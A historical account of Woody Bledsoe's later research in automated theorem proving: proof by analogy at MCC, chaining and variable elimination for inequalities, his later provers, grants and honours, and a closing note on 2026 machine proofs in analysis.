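Bledsoe continued his own research in automated reasoning while he ran the AI group, mainly on proof by analogy, in which a program uses the known proof of one theorem to guide its search for a proof of a similar one. In November 1985, three months after his presidential address, he wrote a memo called "The Use of Analogy in Automatic Proof Discovery." It is number ATP-83 in a report series from the university's mathematics department, which he and his students had been adding to since the 1970s and which continued during his leave. MCC evidently reissued the memo in 1986 as its own report, AI-158-86.

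His other papers from these years were short or general. *What Is Automated Theorem Proving?* (Bledsoe and Henschen, 1985) took up six pages of the first issue of the *Journal of Automated Reasoning*, and *Some Thoughts on Proof Discovery* (1986) was a nine-page conference paper. He and his colleague Hodges also turned a 1987 conference talk into a long survey, in which they wrote of analogy that "we do very little that is absolutely new." As a vice president with a staff to manage, he probably had little time to build provers himself, but he kept supervising students, one of whom, Tie Cheng Wang, finished his doctorate in 1986.

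### The analogy experiments

Mathematicians often reuse old proofs. In *Change of Representation in Theorem Proving by Analogy*, Melis (1993) quotes Gerd Faltings, who proved a famous conjecture in number theory, as saying that an important part of his proof already existed and he only had to transfer it. An old proof could help a program even more, because the program must choose its next step from many permitted ones, and the corresponding step in the old proof is a good guess.

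Bishop Brock, Shaun Cooper and William Pierce tested this idea at MCC. Melis calls them Bledsoe's students, though none of them earned a doctorate under him. They wrote a preliminary report for MCC in October 1986, another in August 1987, and a month later a user's manual for "Box," presumably their prover. Their 1988 paper, *Analogical Reasoning and Proof Discovery*, presented the work at the field's main conference.

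The 1988 paper acknowledges partial support from a National Science Foundation grant. Grantome's *Research on Automatic Theorem Proving and Applications* lists Bledsoe as the holder, at the University of Texas, with $414,713 for March 1987 to August 1990. The grant's number and fiscal year suggest he applied in 1986, while he was still running the AI group. The money went to the university, which is consistent with Lenat's recollection that MCC took none from the government. The grant began five months after the preliminary report, so MCC probably paid for the earliest experiments.

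Brock and colleagues used a natural deduction prover, which splits a goal into subgoals. According to Melis, the user first specified which symbols, definitions and known results in the two problems corresponded. The program then tried to repeat each step of the guiding proof in the new one. When a step did not work, it tried to make the two proofs correspond again, often by adding intermediate steps. In one technique, "Double Entry Fetching," the program looked ahead to the next rule in the guiding proof and searched for a known result that would let it apply that rule.

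Their main example started from a proof about the limit of a sum and ended with one about the limit of a product. The version here illustrates the method and is not a record of what the program did. Suppose that the terms aₙ of one sequence approach A, and the terms bₙ of another approach B. To prove that aₙ + bₙ approaches A + B, one has to show that the error eventually stays below any tolerance ε, however small:

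1. Regroup the error: (aₙ + bₙ) − (A + B) = (aₙ − A) + (bₙ − B).
2. The size of the error is therefore at most |aₙ − A| + |bₙ − B|.
3. Go far enough along both sequences for each of these two parts to stay below ε/2. The error is then below ε.

For the product, the user tells the program that multiplication takes the place of addition. Step 1 becomes aₙbₙ − AB = (aₙ − A)(bₙ − B), which is false. For example, if A = 2, B = 3, aₙ = 2.1 and bₙ = 3.1, the left side is 0.51 and the right side is 0.01.

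The way around this is to subtract aₙB and add it back, which gives aₙbₙ − AB = aₙ(bₙ − B) + B(aₙ − A). It follows that

|aₙbₙ − AB| ≤ |aₙ||bₙ − B| + |B||aₙ − A|.

With the same numbers, the right side is 2.1 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.51. The error is again no larger than the sum of two parts, so the program can return to the guiding proof at step 3.

Step 3 needs one more change, because each difference now has a multiplier, and one of them, |aₙ|, varies with n. A sequence that approaches a limit is bounded, so some positive number M is at least as large as |B| and every |aₙ|. If both differences stay below ε/(2M), the error stays below ε. The textbook *Mathematical Analysis Volume I* (2023) has the same proof with the two sequences swapped.

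The proof for sums therefore gives the outline, which is to split the error into two parts and make each one small. It does not give the term aₙB or the bound M. A program that already stores a suitable result about products only needs to look it up, but inventing the extra term would be much harder.

### How much the old proof helped

Bledsoe, Boyer and W. H. Henneman had already published computer proofs of the standard limit theorems, including the product theorem, in 1972. Their program used a "limit heuristic," which tries to write the quantity that must become small as a multiple of something already known to be small, plus a remainder. The repaired line above has this form, with aₙ multiplying bₙ − B and B(aₙ − A) as the remainder. But someone had to write that rule specifically for limits, whereas a prover guided by earlier proofs could, in principle, work in any subject where it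 had a similar proof to follow.

Earlier analogy programs had been more rigid. Robert Kling's ZORBA, described in 1971, matched symbols mainly to guess which assumptions the new proof would need, while J. C. Munyer's program translated the formula at each step. Stephen Owen later showed that both approaches failed even on simple analogies. Brock and colleagues were right to concentrate on what to do when a translated step fails.

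Melis objected that their program, like the others, still translated proofs one step at a time. In a study of a textbook on automata theory, she found that mathematicians often have to restate a theorem before they can see its resemblance to another. A program cannot find such a resemblance by matching symbols. In the MCC experiments the user did the initial matching, so the program did not discover analogies itself, which Lenat hoped Cyc would do.

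Brock and colleagues called their work preliminary and their results promising. They timed the prover with and without analogy in only one experiment, which is not enough to show how often analogy would save time.

Melis (1996) pointed out in *When to Prove Theorems by Analogy?* that storing, finding and replaying an old proof can take longer than proving the new theorem from scratch. She got this point from Christoph Walther, who had helped develop one of the methods, and she complained that most papers on the subject had ignored the time these steps take.

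Melis still found cases where analogy helped. One was a problem Bledsoe had posed, which was to adapt a proof of the Heine–Borel theorem on a line to a rectangle in the plane. On a line, the theorem is that if a family of open sets covers a closed interval, finitely many of those sets cover it. Analogy cut the number of subgoals needing human help from 32 to 1, although someone also had to supply the theorem to use as a guide. In another test, a program reused decisions from earlier in the same proof, so storage and matching took few resources. It was faster on all nine theorems, by 4 to 20 percent.

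These results suggest that analogy is most useful when it replaces human work, or when ordinary search is slow or fails. They do not vindicate the MCC prover, because they came from later programs with different designs.

### Inequalities without the axioms

Proofs about limits depend on inequalities, and Bledsoe had another way of making inequalities easier for a computer to handle. Transitivity, the axiom that if x < y and y < z, then x < z, causes the most trouble. Suppose a resolution prover is given a < b, b < c and c < d, and has to prove that a < d. It can combine a < b with the axiom in two ways, to get "if b < z, then a < z" and "if x < a, then x < b." The other two facts also yield two statements each, so the prover has six new conditional statements before it has combined any two of the original facts.

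The axiom also combines with itself to produce a longer version that links four numbers instead of three. This combines with the original to link five, and so on without end. Proofs about real numbers often also need a density axiom, which states that another number lies between any two. This lets the prover keep producing new numbers, each of which it can compare with the rest. In 1989, Bledsoe wrote a report on the problems these axioms cause.

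In *Variable Elimination and Chaining in a Resolution-based Prover for Inequalities* (1980), Bledsoe and Hines removed the axioms and built their effects into the prover's rules. Chaining replaces the transitivity axiom by deriving a < c directly from a < b and b < c. In the example, the prover derives a < c and b < d in one round and a < d in the next, with no intermediate conditional statements.

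Variable elimination removes the need for the density axiom. Variables enlarge the search in resolution because a variable can match almost anything. The prover can replace the statement "for all x, x ≤ a or b ≤ x" with b ≤ a, which does not contain x, because the two are equivalent. If a were less than b, some number would lie strictly between them, and the statement would be false for that number. Conversely, if b ≤ a, any number greater than a is also greater than b.

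This works only if there is always another number between any two. It fails for whole numbers, because every whole number is at most 3 or at least 4, but 4 is not less than or equal to 3. The method also requires that any two numbers be comparable, as real numbers are.

Dropping the axioms risked losing some proofs, so Bledsoe and Hines needed to show that the prover was still complete. Bledsoe, Kunen and Shostak proved part of this in *Completeness results for inequality provers* (1985). The paper appeared while Bledsoe was at MCC, but it continued the 1980 work, and they had probably done much of the research before he took leave. Hines completed the proof in 1992. Bledsoe had been willing to give up completeness when he turned to natural deduction, but his work on it here shows that he still valued a guarantee when he could get one.

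### Back at the university

Bledsoe returned to the University of Texas in 1987 and held the Peter O'Donnell Jr. Chair in Computing Systems until he retired in 1994. He and Hines developed the ideas about inequalities into a prover called Str+ve. According to the University of Texas at Austin memorial, by 1990 it had proved that the limit of a sum is the sum of the limits and that combining two continuous functions gives another continuous function. It had also proved that a nonempty, closed and bounded set of real numbers has a largest member, and that a continuous function takes every value between any two of its values. Students learn all four theorems in a first course on analysis, the branch of mathematics that makes calculus rigorous. General resolution provers had usually succeeded on problems with a few hand-picked axioms and little algebra.

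In 1990 Bledsoe also published a set of challenge problems in elementary analysis. Limit problems remained a useful test long afterward. In *Proof Planning Limit Problems with Multiple Strategies*, Meier and Melis (2004) call them the most influential case study in developing the proof planner of OMEGA, a German theorem-proving system.

Some theorems in analysis require a prover to find a suitable set as well as suitable numbers. For example, a continuous function that is negative at 0 and positive at 1 must equal zero somewhere in between. To prove this, a mathematician can take the set of all points from 0 to 1 where the function is zero or less. The function equals zero at the smallest number that is at least as large as every point in the set. A general method for finding such sets had existed since 1973, but it was very inefficient. In 1977 Bledsoe introduced a narrower method that always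 chose the largest set meeting the conditions, and in 1993 he and his student Guo Wei Feng extended it and proved a form of completeness.

Bledsoe worked mainly on analogy in his last years. His 1995 prover chose a guiding theorem from a database, matched its symbols to those of the new theorem and followed an outline of its proof. It recovered from failure differently from the MCC program. Mathematicians sometimes discover late in a proof that an early choice was wrong. When Bledsoe's program got stuck, it worked out what condition would let it finish and passed that condition back so that it could revise its earlier choices.

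He tested it on a theorem from his own group's early work. In 1971 Boyer had introduced locking, which restricts the combinations that a resolution prover may make, and had proved it complete. Bledsoe gave the program an outline of the completeness proof for ordinary resolution and had it try to prove the result for locking, in the simpler case without variables. The first attempt showed that the program needed a restriction on which part of a clause to select when splitting it. With that restriction added, the second attempt succeeded. The analogy was much harder than the one between sums and products, though the outline supplied the essential ideas and left out many small steps.

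The National Science Foundation kept funding this research, but apparently at a lower rate. The grant that began in 1987 averaged about $120,000 a year. Grantome lists a grant of $100,895 for 1991 to 1993, or about $50,000 a year, and a renewal that averaged about $40,000 a year from 1994. Bledsoe may have had other grants at the same time. The renewal's summary still described analogy as "an important long term goal," so about eight years after his MCC memo he did not consider the problem solved.

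In 1991 Bledsoe received a distinguished service award from the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence and the Milestone Prize for automated theorem proving from the American Mathematical Society (AMS). According to the AMS's *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes*, the only earlier winners of the Milestone Prize were Hao Wang and J. Alan Robinson, the inventor of resolution. The AMS cited Bledsoe's work on proving theorems with and without resolution, his study of inequalities in analysis and his interactive provers. Boyer and J Moore won a companion prize for current research that year. In November researchers came to Austin from around the world for a symposium marking Bledsoe's seventieth birthday.

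In the spring of 1993, Bledsoe noticed that his speech was slurred, and a neurologist diagnosed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease. He worked on analogy until he could no longer hold a pen and died on October 4, 1995.

By 2026, machine proof in analysis had gone far beyond the textbook theorems that Bledsoe gave his provers. In October, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In Bledsoe's day, the AMS also administered a Leibniz Prize for a "substantial" theorem in which a computer played a major role, and the standard was high enough for a Fields Medal candidate. The society lists no winner and no longer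 has funding for the prize, but the local smoothing proof would probably have qualified, since it also settles two other central conjectures in analysis.
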